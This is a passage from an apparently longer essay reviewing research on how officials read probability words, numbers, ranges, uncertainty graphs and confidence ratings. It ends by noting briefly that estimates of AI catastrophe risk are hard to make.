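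Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the assumptions about readers. They proposed three ways false confidence in a number could do harm. Officials might become more willing to approve risky actions, stop looking for more information too soon, or give too much weight to whatever the analyst said, good or bad.

The researchers recruited 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public online. In the first experiment, 208 of the officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Each person saw all the probabilities either as words or as percentages, then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. The other 199 officials read only a version of the hostage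 rescue in which the hostages were either "likely" to be at the compound or had a 65% chance of being there. The researchers told everyone that the estimates were subjective and that the information was incomplete.

Officials were no more willing to act when likelihoods were given in numbers instead of words. Among the 199 officials, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The public was also more cautious with numbers. But among the 208 officials who read all three scenarios, overall support changed by only a tenth of a point, which could easily have been chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that using numbers doesn't make officials more willing to act than that it makes them more cautious.

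The choice of percentages may explain some of the caution. The researchers replaced "unlikely" with 35% when describing the danger to civilians, because 35% was near the middle of that term's band on their scale. But an earlier review of how people use these words, which the researchers cite, put "unlikely" at about 16%. Officials who saw the number may have read about a more dangerous mission than those who saw the word. If so, the experiment is further evidence that the words were misleading, but a weaker test of whether numbers seem too scientific.

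In the second experiment, the 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public made the estimates, using either percentages or seven terms for likelihood to answer 35 questions on world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. The researchers graded them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 60% scores 0.16 if the statement is true and 0.36 if it is false.

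Officials who used percentages had scores 14% worse than those who used words. Their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used words. This is a real disadvantage of numbers, but its size is uncertain because the researchers had to assign a number to each word. Other reasonable choices reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. The gap came mostly from the weakest estimators, and there was no significant difference among the better half.

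Training may reduce the problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a later study of 1,894 national security officials.

### What forecasts lose when rounded into words

Lowenthal's premise that the extra exactness adds no information can also be tested. If 72% is no more informative than "likely", then rounding it to the middle of the "likely" band shouldn't make forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this in their 2018 study, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In those forecasts, 1,832 people answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

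The researchers scored the original percentages, rounded each one to the middle of its band, and scored them again. With only two bands, a 90% forecast becomes 75%. If the event happens, the forecast's Brier score worsens from 0.01 to about 0.06. Two bands roughly match phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three match low, moderate and high confidence. Analysts often use these terms as if they meant probability, but Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) stress in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that confidence and probability are different.

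| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bands of the 2015 US intelligence scale | 0.7% worse | 0.5% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 0.5% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% worse | 5.9% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% worse | 15.0% worse | 562.0% worse |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses look very large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so even a small absolute loss is large in relative terms. The median loss on a question was much smaller, at 10.2% for seven equal bands and 141.7% for two.

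Rounding lost information, so Lowenthal's premise is wrong for forecasts like these, but for most people a good seven-term scale lost very little. Combining this result with Budescu's gives a stronger argument for numbers. Friedman and colleagues assumed that a reader would translate each word back into the middle of its band, but Budescu's volunteers often put the word in the wrong band, so the loss between a real analyst and a real official is probably larger than the table shows.

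In the study, superforecasters were accurate enough, on average, to justify dividing the probability scale into about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. A superforecaster's 60% and 70% therefore probably mean different things, but this result does not support distinguishing 63% from 64%.

### Very small probabilities

These findings do not show that anyone can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. The tournament's questions closed on average 76 days after a forecast, and judges could check every answer. The evidence for precision was also weakest for the most extreme forecasts. For probabilities below about 14% or above about 86%, rounding to seven equal bands slightly improved the median score across all forecasters, although superforecasters still lost accuracy.

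Brier scores also can't show much about tiny probabilities. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecaster's error. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01 to the expected score. Saying 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in a million adds about 0.000001, which is 10,000 times less, even though the forecast is wrong by a factor of a thousand. The researchers also tried a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but they had to count every forecast of 0% as 1% to avoid infinite penalties.

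Rare disasters provide too few outcomes to check an estimate against, and a different score wouldn't change that. The premise that the evidence can't support an exact number is therefore much stronger for these risks than for elections or missile tests.

Officials' reactions to such numbers are also unknown. The 199 officials read a version of the hostage rescue in which the lowest probability was 35%, which most people would recognize as someone's judgment. A figure such as 1 in 20,000 looks more like the result of a calculation, and officials may trust it more than they should.

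## How officials read ranges and graphs

A range is the simplest way to stop a figure such as 1 in 20,000 from looking more certain than it is, and most official guides recommend one. Researchers know little about how officials interpret ranges. *How the public and professional partners make sense of information about risk*, a report from Britain's Environment Agency, found very little work on professional readers, and more on medicine and weather forecasting. A few studies have tested officials, and their results are less clear-cut than the guides suggest.

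### What a range leaves out

If an analyst tells a minister only that a chemical in the water supply will kill between 10 and 1,000 people, the minister doesn't know how likely the death toll is to fall within that range. If the probability is 90%, with the rest split evenly above and below the range, there is a 1 in 20 chance of more than 1,000 deaths. If it is only 50%, the chance is 1 in 4.

Even if the analyst states the share, the minister can't see which values inside the range are more likely. If they are all about equally likely, the average is around 500 deaths. If the estimate follows a log-normal curve, like the one Rasmussen's team assumed for the control rods, the average is about 270. If there are two rival models, one predicting about 20 deaths and the other about 800, a figure in the middle is less likely than one near either end.

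The range also doesn't show what lies beyond its ends. With the log-normal curve, the 1-in-20 cases above 1,000 account for about 40% of the expected deaths, so a minister who took the top of the range for the worst case would overlook a large part of the danger.

Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017) that people tend to interpret an unexplained range in the way that suits their existing views. Someone who dislikes regulation might assume that the true figure for the chemical is near 10, while someone who worries about pollution might assume that it is near 1,000, and both could cite the same official range. The effect weakened when the researchers made it clearer how the values were distributed within the range, so an analyst can reduce it by adding a sentence such as "values near 100 are much more likely than values near either end".

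### What four kinds of graph show

A graph can supply some of what a bare range omits, but each common type makes some things easy to see and others hard.

A density curve has the possible values along the bottom, and its height shows how likely each value is relative to the others. It makes it easy to see the most likely value, or two humps where two models disagree. But the probability of a range of results is the area under that part of the curve, and few people can judge areas by eye. The average is also hard to find. On an ordinary scale, the curve for the chemical with the log-normal estimate peaks at about 14 deaths and trails off far to the right. Half the probability lies above 100 deaths, and the average is about 270.

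On a cumulative curve, the height at each value is the probability that the true figure is no higher than that value. To find the chance of more than 1,000 deaths, an official finds 1,000 on the bottom axis, reads the height of the curve there and subtracts it from 100%. If the height is 95%, the chance is 5%. This is useful to a regulator who needs to know the chance of exceeding a legal limit. The most likely value is harder to see because it is marked only by the curve being steepest there, and the average isn't marked at all.

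A box plot reduces the estimate to a line for the middle value, a box around the central possibilities and whiskers that extend further out. An analyst can print the numbers on it and fit many boxes side by side. But the plot doesn't show the distribution's shape, so an estimate with two peaks can look the same as an estimate with one.

A fan chart shows a forecast over time, with a central line and shaded bands that usually widen further ahead. It makes it obvious that uncertainty grows, but it doesn't show how probability is distributed within each band or anything beyond the outermost one. If the bands together cover 90% of the probability, the true figure will fall outside the shading about one time in ten.

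Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, tested nine displays on 49 well-educated people with limited technical training. The test examined whether readers could work out, for example, the probability that a quantity was above a certain value or between two values. Different displays worked best for different questions. Readers of density curves tended to mistake the peak for the mean. For the chemical, that mistake would lead them to read the average as 14 deaths instead of 270. Cumulative curves shown alone badly misled some readers about the mean. People with a rusty knowledge of statistics did no better than the others, and even those with a good basic knowledge did worse than the researchers would have liked.

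Ibrekk and Morgan recommended showing a density curve and a cumulative curve together, with a solid point marking the mean on both. The point should prevent the worst error, because readers no longer have to find the mean themselves. But readers may not have the time or patience for two graphs, one of which may be unfamiliar.

### Seven former environmental officials

The most detailed study of senior officials is *Not a Sure Thing* (Krupnick, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2006), which the Environmental Protection Agency funded. Researchers at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, gave a mock briefing to seven people who had been assistant or deputy administrators of the agency between 1989 and 2004. They chose officials at this level because such officials were less likely to know the techniques of uncertainty analysis, and because a misreading by one of them could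 matter a great deal.

The briefing was about a hypothetical tightening of the Clean Air Interstate Rule. The officials could leave the rule unchanged, cut the cap on nitrogen oxide emissions by a further 20% in 2020 (the intermediate option), or cut it by 40% (the stringent option). The researchers had adjusted their analysis to make the choice a close one. The table gives the main results for 2025, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

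| | Intermediate option | Stringent option |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 254 (65 to 443) | 466 (122 to 810) |
| Total benefits, $ million | 720 (255 to 1,184) | 1,351 (509 to 2,194) |
| Cost, $ million | 710 | 1,340 |
| Net benefits, $ million | 10 (−455 to 474) | 11 (−831 to 854) |

The expected net benefits are almost identical, but the range for the stringent option is about 1.8 times as wide. An official who looked only at the point estimates would have no reason to prefer either option. The researchers' models couldn't produce a range for costs, so the ranges for net benefits reflect only the uncertainty in benefits. Several officials were troubled by the missing cost range and said that, in their experience, cost estimates were often too high.

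The officials saw seven slides. After each one, the researchers asked the officials whether they had enough information to choose and, if so, what they would choose.

The first two slides were tables, one of health effects and costs and the other of benefits in dollars. All seven officials could read them easily. Several used the first to calculate the cost per death prevented, which is about $2.8 million for the intermediate option and $2.9 million for the stringent one if the other health benefits are ignored. Nearly all were more comfortable with figures like these than with net benefits, which many felt combined too much into one number. Two were skeptical about putting a dollar value on health at all.

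The officials next saw two pie charts showing the probability that each option's benefits would exceed its costs. This was about 53% for both, so the charts looked nearly the same. Some officials said the charts gave them more confidence in their decision, while others found them too crude. The charts left out the main difference between the options, which was how much money the country could lose or gain.

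The box plots were easy to understand but unpopular. Several officials said the plots repeated what was in the tables, and some felt that the boxes drew their attention to the middle and away from the extremes. The order of the slides may partly explain the complaint about repetition, since the officials had already seen the same intervals as numbers. Three officials would have preferred a plot of total benefits.

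#### Density curves and the middle option

The officials liked the density curves best of the standard uncertainty graphs and called them intuitive and persuasive. But most also said the curves drew them toward the intermediate option. The two curves had nearly the same center, but the stringent option had the wider spread, so its curve was lower and flatter, with tails that reached much further into both losses and gains. Krupnick and colleagues connected this to an experiment by Siebenmorgen and colleagues, in which seeing an asset's past returns as a density curve instead of a bar chart made investors more conscious of the extremes and led them to judge the asset riskier.

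This effect isn't necessarily a mistake, since the stringent option could have lost more than $800 million and an official may reasonably want to avoid that. But it could also have gained more than $800 million, and the officials mostly talked about avoiding a major error. The researchers suggested that analysts who use density curves should explain that choosing the narrower curve means giving up the chance of a much larger health gain. That seems right, and the explanation would take only a sentence.

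#### Why the cumulative curves failed

Only one official had any experience with cumulative curves. The curves took the longest to explain, and most of the group still didn't find them helpful. Even the official who knew them would not have shown them to most decision makers, because they were too hard to explain.

The problem was partly unfamiliarity, but the decision itself probably made it worse. A cumulative curve is most useful for reading the chance of passing a threshold, and the obvious threshold here was zero net benefits. Both options had about a 47% chance of falling below it, so the curves met near the one point an official would naturally look up. The options differed mainly in their spread, which a reader has to infer from how steeply each curve rises. If one option had been much more likely than the other to lose money, the graph might have been more useful.

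One official saw an advantage in the cumulative curve, which seemed more neutral than the density curve because it didn't push the reader toward the intermediate option. It is hard to know how much this advantage matters when most readers couldn't use the cumulative curve.

#### Where the uncertainty came from

The last slide showed how much each input contributed to the uncertainty in net benefits. The inputs included the effect of pollution on death rates, the dollar value placed on a life, future gas prices and population growth. Four officials found the slide very helpful. Several asked what was causing the uncertainty before reaching it, so the researchers showed it to them earlier.

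One official said the chart separated the uncertainties they could do something about from those they couldn't. If the uncertainty came from population projections, they could decide which projection was most reasonable, but "If it's coming from the science, I can't do much about that." Seven years later, the Institute of Medicine committee recommended making much the same distinction. Two officials found the chart useless because they had already assumed, correctly, that death rates and the value of a life were the biggest sources of uncertainty.

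The design of such a chart probably matters. Thompson and Bloom interviewed the agency's risk managers in the early 1990s, in an earlier study that Krupnick and colleagues describe. Many of the managers found the usual chart for this purpose fairly confusing. This chart, a "tornado graph", stacks bars by size, with the most important input at the top. The managers rated the density curve most favorably, although some would have liked a cumulative curve, which the study had not included.

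#### What they chose

Three of the seven chose the intermediate option. One chose the stringent option and accepted the risk of a large loss for the chance of a very large health gain. One would have done nothing, because both estimates were close to zero and very uncertain. Another would have chosen between the intermediate and stringent options based on the agency's strength relative to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major rules. The last would have prepared both options for review and recommended the stringent one.

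Those who favored the intermediate option cited its narrower range and the possibility of doing more later. They also noted that the analysis had left out ecological benefits, which would have raised the total. Only three of the seven officials chose this option outright, and two chose or would have recommended the stringent one, so the study's summary that officials "strongly favored" the intermediate option is too strong.

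Politics influenced the officials at least as much as the graphs did. One might have proposed the stringent option while preferring the intermediate one, to leave room for concessions in negotiations. Others worried that critics could seize on the lower end of a published range. One official said, "The answer is not in these graphs," and all seven said that a real decision would need much more information, such as who would bear the costs and how the rule compared with earlier ones.

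The study included only seven former officials. If four of seven randomly chosen officials like a chart, the share of all such officials who would like it could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. These seven weren't randomly chosen, and they had nothing at stake because they had left office. Everyone also saw every display, so the study can't show that any one display changed a decision. Its evidence on density curves is what the officials said about their own reactions.

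The study's most useful finding may be that the researchers preferred box plots and cumulative curves, while the officials they briefed preferred tables and density curves. An analyst therefore shouldn't choose a display just because it works well for analysts. The researchers expected box plots to become more useful when there were more options to compare, because a graph with six overlapping density curves would be very hard to read.

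### What readers can work out

Asking people which graph they like doesn't show whether they understand it. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested both preference and understanding in *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper. Fan charts had become controversial at the Bank after Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping them in a review. He argued that they conveyed little that the Bank couldn't communicate more directly.

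The researchers recruited 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics doctoral students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person saw invented inflation forecasts in five of six formats: a single line, a fan chart with 70% and 90% bands, a 99% range, a box plot, a speedometer-style dial, and a plot of separate forecasters' predictions. Participants could earn a bonus for correct answers.

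About 80% of the public and more than 95% of the experts could identify the most likely value, with no significant difference between formats. This is good evidence against the common worry that a range will distract readers from the central figure.

The formats differed much more when the researchers asked how likely inflation was to fall between two values. By their estimates, about 50% of the public answered correctly with a fan chart, 42% with a box plot or a dial, and 17% with a range. The 17% probably understates how well people understood the range, because the researchers did not count as correct another answer that they considered understandable. About 80% of the experts answered correctly with a fan chart.

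The single-line forecast contained no information about uncertainty, so the correct response was that one couldn't tell how uncertain it was. Half of the public said so, but the other half thought the forecast showed little uncertainty. When the researchers asked for the probability of a particular outcome, more than three-quarters of the public gave one, although the forecast provided no basis for it. Nearly all the experts recognized that the information was missing. A point estimate can therefore give lay readers a false sense of precision even if the analyst never claims to be certain.

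People's preferences among formats did not reliably predict how well they understood them. Both groups rated the single line as the easiest format to understand, though it gave the least information. They disliked the dial, yet the public read probabilities from it about as well as from a box plot. The fan chart ranked second for ease and produced the best or nearly the best scores on most of the questions about uncertainty. These results are a reason for caution about the findings from the seven former officials, because Krupnick and colleagues mostly recorded their opinions and did not test them.

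There is less evidence on how well working officials handle probabilities. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The researchers asked for the probability that global warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. Warming must fall in exactly one of these, so the four answers should add up to 100%. Worryingly, only 18% of the policymakers gave answers that did.

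Earlier studies found similar errors among doctors, lawyers and options traders, so these errors aren't unique to climate officials. They suggest that analysts shouldn't expect officials to combine several probabilities from a graph in their heads. If the chance of passing a threshold matters to the decision, printing that number on the graph is safer.

Scientific American (2019) describes another format that might help, the quantile dot plot, which replaces the smooth curve with separate dots. In a plot with 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance, so the reader can count the dots above 1,000 deaths instead of judging the area under a curve. None of the studies of officials described here included this format.

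### What readers believe afterward

An official can read a graph correctly and still not accept what it implies. After the policymakers in Paris gave their probabilities, Bosetti and colleagues showed them the projections of 30 climate models for a particular path of future emissions. They then asked the policymakers to give their probabilities again, assuming emissions would follow that path.

Each policymaker saw one of three box plots, chosen at random. The first had a box covering 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean. The second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third had a dot for every model. (In the Bank of England study, by contrast, the box covered 50%, so a reader who had learned one convention would misread the other.)

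Most policymakers (61%) moved their probabilities only part of the way toward the models'. About 19% adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly, and 18% didn't change any of their four answers. On average, the overall distance between each policymaker's probabilities and the models' fell only from 0.41 to 0.32, and the final answers were closer to the person's original views than to the projections. A comparison group of 113 business students, who had prepared for a simulated climate negotiation, started from similar views but moved closer to the models.

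The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were, which may be one reason they changed them less. Negotiators also changed their answers less than the other policymakers did, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some policymakers may have doubted that emissions would follow the stated path and answered accordingly, although the researchers had told them to assume it. The study can't separate these explanations.

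Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge of the models should have adopted the projections. That goes a little too far, because thirty models can share the same mistake, and an official might sensibly allow for outcomes beyond all of them. But this would justify spreading the probabilities more widely. It doesn't explain why the probabilities stayed so close to the official's earlier opinion.

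The third format, which showed every model, helped somewhat. Policymakers who saw it were more likely to move their estimates toward the projections, though not for warming above 4°C. Adding only the outlying models made no difference. The full set had no statistically significant advantage on other measures, such as overall distance from the projections, and students showed no benefit from it. The result is promising for this kind of graph but too weak to support a general rule.

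#### Do officials notice how wide an interval is?

A wide interval should change a reader's mind less than a narrow one. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested whether it does with 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, typically program officers and mid-level staff in government agencies. The rest were researchers or people who ran aid programs.

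Each participant first estimated how much a hypothetical program, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrollment. They spread probability over a set of possible effects, which showed both what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw new results with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one, or none, and gave their estimate again.

The researchers compared these answers with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the reader should move a fraction *k* of the way from the old estimate to the new result:

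k = (variance of old estimate) / (variance of old estimate + variance of new result)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Suppose an official expects enrollment to rise by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new study finds a rise of 4. If the study's standard deviation is 0.5, the study gets a weight of k = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the official should expect a rise of 3.6 points. If the study's standard deviation is 2, then k = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the official should expect a rise of only 2.4 points. An official who ignored the study's interval would give the same answer in both cases.

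Vivalt and Coville found that participants adjusted too little for the width of the interval, but only one of the three versions of their main test gave a statistically significant result. A separate calculation for each participant showed more clearly that the typical person gave new results more weight than their intervals justified. The answers were also noisy. Only 55% of updated estimates fell between the participant's earlier estimate and the new result, and many others moved away from the evidence or overshot it. The researchers found no significant difference in this bias between policymakers, aid staff and academic researchers.

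Participants also reacted more strongly to good news than to bad. The researchers simulated someone with both biases reading six studies, a typical number for a topic in development economics. That person ended up with a 95% interval 2.2 percentage points wide, when the evidence supported one 3.2 points wide. Reporting an honest range for each study would therefore not prevent false precision, because readers would introduce it when they combined the studies.

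Two changes to the presentation helped. People responded more appropriately to the precision of a result when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, perhaps because they could more easily see why 5,000 families are better evidence than 50. In a separate exercise about temperatures, they responded more to new information when they also saw the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the possibilities. This fits Dieckmann's finding that readers benefit from knowing more about what is inside the range.

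#### What happens after a forecast fails

In the second part of the Bank of England study, members of the public predicted inflation, saw a central bank's forecast as either a single line or a fan chart, and revised their predictions. They then learned that the forecast had missed, and the bank issued a new one. Each person could go through this twice, and the researchers analyzed 1,598 rounds.

At first the single line was slightly more persuasive, and readers of fan charts ended up about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast. But after inflation moved away from the path the bank had predicted, fan-chart readers stayed closer to the bank's forecast, by an average of 0.05 points across all such misses and about 0.25 points when inflation came in far too high. McMahon and colleagues call this an "insurance policy" for the bank's reputation.

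Their results don't support their further claim that the benefit lasted after the bank issued its new forecast, because by then the difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. The insurance is also less useful to a regulator of rare disasters than to a central bank, because years may pass before any event shows whether the estimate was reasonable.

Fan charts did less to correct people's overconfidence. The researchers asked people for a lower and an upper bound that would almost certainly contain the true inflation rate. Between 65% and 75% gave a range narrower than the middle half of past inflation, although a range that narrow would miss about half the time if the future resembled the past. A fan chart with a 90% band widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle half, while a 70% band had little effect at first. The percentage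 a band covers therefore seems to influence how much uncertainty readers accept, but even the wide bands left most of the overconfidence uncorrected.

*Presenting uncertainty in health risk assessment* (1995) reported three studies, each with 180 to 272 people, who read stories about environmental problems. Graphics may have helped them notice the uncertainty. But when an agency discussed the uncertainty in its estimates, some readers took this as a sign of honesty and others as a sign of incompetence.

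### What officials choose

Few studies have observed choices with real consequences. In one that did, Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a small amount of money among a cash payment program, a school meals program and further research. They told participants they would carry out one person's allocation, chosen at random, and later did so. Participants saw real results for both programs, with the cash payment results chosen at random for each person.

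Participants gave the cash payment program 7.1 percentage points more of the money when its estimated effects were one percentage point higher. When the intervals extended 5 points either way instead of 2, they gave the program 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more. So they noticed the width of the intervals, and the wider intervals affected their spending about as much as a one-point change in the estimate.

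This seems to conflict with how little the intervals affected their stated beliefs, but the two parts of the experiment used different data and different tasks. It may be easier to see that a result is uncertain and hold back some money than to calculate how far the result should shift an estimate. Paying for research is also a sensible response to a wide interval if the research can narrow it in time.

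Uncertainty can lead people to discard information altogether. Krupnick and colleagues describe an experiment by Van Dijk and Zeelenberg, who asked people whether they would invest in a new Chinese restaurant. Some learned from a survey that 15% of local diners had a strong interest in Chinese food, and others that 35% did. Both groups were more willing to invest than people who had no survey results. But people who learned that one survey had found 15% and another 35% were no more willing to invest than those with no results.

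If officials react in the same way, an unexplained range could lead to a worse decision than either end of it alone. But in Vivalt and Coville's experiment, wide intervals reduced participants' support for cash payments without making them ignore the size of the estimated effect. Those participants had a central estimate for each study, while the restaurant investors had to reconcile two conflicting figures on their own. This difference is a good argument for including a central estimate with a range.

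In research by Stone and colleagues, cited by Krupnick and colleagues, adding graphics to the numbers for a low-probability risk made people willing to pay more to reduce it. It is hard to say whether this is an improvement. People who saw only the numbers may have given the danger too little attention, or the graphics may have made a tiny risk look large.

The density curve drew the former officials toward the intermediate option more than the cumulative curve did. Researchers can test whether someone has read a probability correctly, but they can't call either choice wrong, because there is no correct amount of caution. An analyst who worries about this effect can show the official the same estimate in two ways, such as a table and a density curve, and ask for a choice after each. If the choice changes, the official's preference depends partly on the display, and the analyst and official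 can discuss the trade-off directly before the official decides.

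## Stating probability and confidence separately

Tables and graphs show an official what an analyst concluded, but rarely how strong the evidence was. Suppose an analyst has tossed a coin 1,000 times, seen 500 heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. A minister then asks whether another country's parliament will ratify a treaty next month. The analyst knows nothing about the country and again answers 50%, though only the coin estimate is based on evidence.

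If the minister had to bet on both the treaty and the coin today, the difference in confidence wouldn't matter, because the best estimate for each is 50%. It matters if the minister can wait, because a call to the embassy might move the treaty estimate to 5% or 95%, while another thousand tosses would barely move the coin estimate. In a similar example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, a 50% election forecast may come from a rigorous study of an even race or from someone who hasn't looked into it.

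A confidence rating is a separate statement of how good the evidence behind a probability is. It differs from a statistical confidence interval. British intelligence analysts give such a rating alongside their likelihood terms, and the United Nations climate panel, the IPCC, has a formal scale for confidence.

### The IPCC's confidence scale

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the panel's current rules. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for combining them, so two teams may give different levels to the same pair of ratings. When evidence is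 limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings and give no confidence level.

Likelihood terms such as "very unlikely" express probability on a scale separate from confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability, or to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. Under these rules, an author could use that phrase for the coin but not for the treaty.

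Officials can run into trouble when they have to combine the two scales. Suppose a report calls a drought "unlikely", meaning a probability below 33%, and adds "medium confidence". An official might reasonably take this to mean that there is an even chance that the probability really is below 33%. The overall chance of drought could then be anywhere from about 17% to 67%, a range too wide to be useful. The panel forbids this reading but doesn't provide another way to combine the two ratings. Its 2007 report had tied "high confidence" to about an 8 in 10 chance, so experienced readers had some reason to read confidence as a probability.

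The guidance avoids most of these cases by having authors state a likelihood only if their confidence in it is high or very high, so they don't need to mention confidence. This works for well-studied quantities, but for a poorly understood disaster the official may get a confidence rating without a probability. According to Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a bare "medium confidence" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". Weakly supported findings may not reach the official at all, because the panel's authors tend to include only their firmest conclusions in the summaries for policymakers.

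A less noticed part of the guidance, more useful against false precision, lists six levels of knowledge about a quantity and what to report at each. If scientists barely understand the process, authors should describe only the evidence and agreement. As knowledge improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, a range, a probability, and finally a full distribution. An analyst who knows only that a risk is nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100,000 can stop at the order of magnitude and explain why.

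### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single confidence rating mixes three things that matter for different decisions. US intelligence agencies define confidence partly by the number of sources, but one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. In 2002 the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. That could have meant that the claim was 90% likely, or that it was 60% likely and most analysts agreed it was probable.

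*Reliability of available evidence* is how far an estimate rests on facts about the case rather than the analyst's earlier assumptions. In standard decision theory, only the probability directly affects a choice that has to be made now. But reliability also affects whether an official can justify doing harm. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons program. Hayden couldn't find the other parts of the program, so he gave the judgment "low confidence". Bush's policy required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

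*Range of reasonable opinion* is how far informed people could differ about the right estimate. When President Obama asked for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the team hunting for him said 95%, and the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Obama asked why they differed, and Morell replied that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, while he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistakes about Iraq. Hearing both estimates let Obama weigh this disagreement for himself, which an average would have hidden.

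*Responsiveness to new information* is how much the estimate would probably change if the official ordered more work and waited for the results. It should influence the timing of a decision more than any other aspect of confidence. In the fall of 2010, Obama told the agencies to keep investigating the compound. By the following spring they had run out of practical ways to learn more, and every delay increased the chance that the people inside would leave. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed. In Syria the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so officials could wait with little risk and might learn a lot. Bush waited and Obama acted, even though analysts were surer about the reactor than about bin Laden.

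A single confidence rating can mislead an official. Any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative and open to dispute, so most analysts would give it low confidence. An official might take this as a reason to wait for better analysis. But more study probably wouldn't change the estimate much in time to help, so an official who has to prepare for such a war may have no reason to delay.

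#### How officials used the three components

Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington to see whether officials respond to these distinctions. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the main probability in each scenario by 15 percentage points. For example, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was either 60% or 75%. They also varied three sentences about whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment.

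All three sentences affected the answers. Analysts' disagreement and the prospect of new information had statistically significant effects on support for acting, while the effect of reliable evidence fell just short of significance. As the researchers had predicted, the prospect of new information had its largest effect on whether to wait, and that effect was twice as large as on any other question.

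Friedman and Zeckhauser hadn't predicted that disagreement among analysts would raise support for gathering more information when further work was unlikely to change the assessment. When further work could change it, average support on a seven-point scale was about 5.2 if the analysts mostly agreed and 5.3 if they didn't. When further work was unlikely to change it, support was 4.3 if they agreed and 5.0 if they disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to handle uncertainty. But it may be a mistake, because waiting has drawbacks and these officials had just read that they would probably learn little from it. An analyst who reports a disagreement should therefore say whether more time would settle it.

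In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave the same rating on all three only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns from question to question. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, they tended to say that they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

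So people can tell the components apart without training. Neither experiment tested whether the ratings were accurate, or whether three statements lead to better decisions than one label such as "low confidence". But the three statements take only three sentences, and an official can act on each.

### Belief and Plausibility

These methods are all hard to apply to estimates of AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate such estimates, and that they depend heavily on theory and judgment about events that have never happened. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes measuring the missing knowledge directly in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability of an AI apocalypse.

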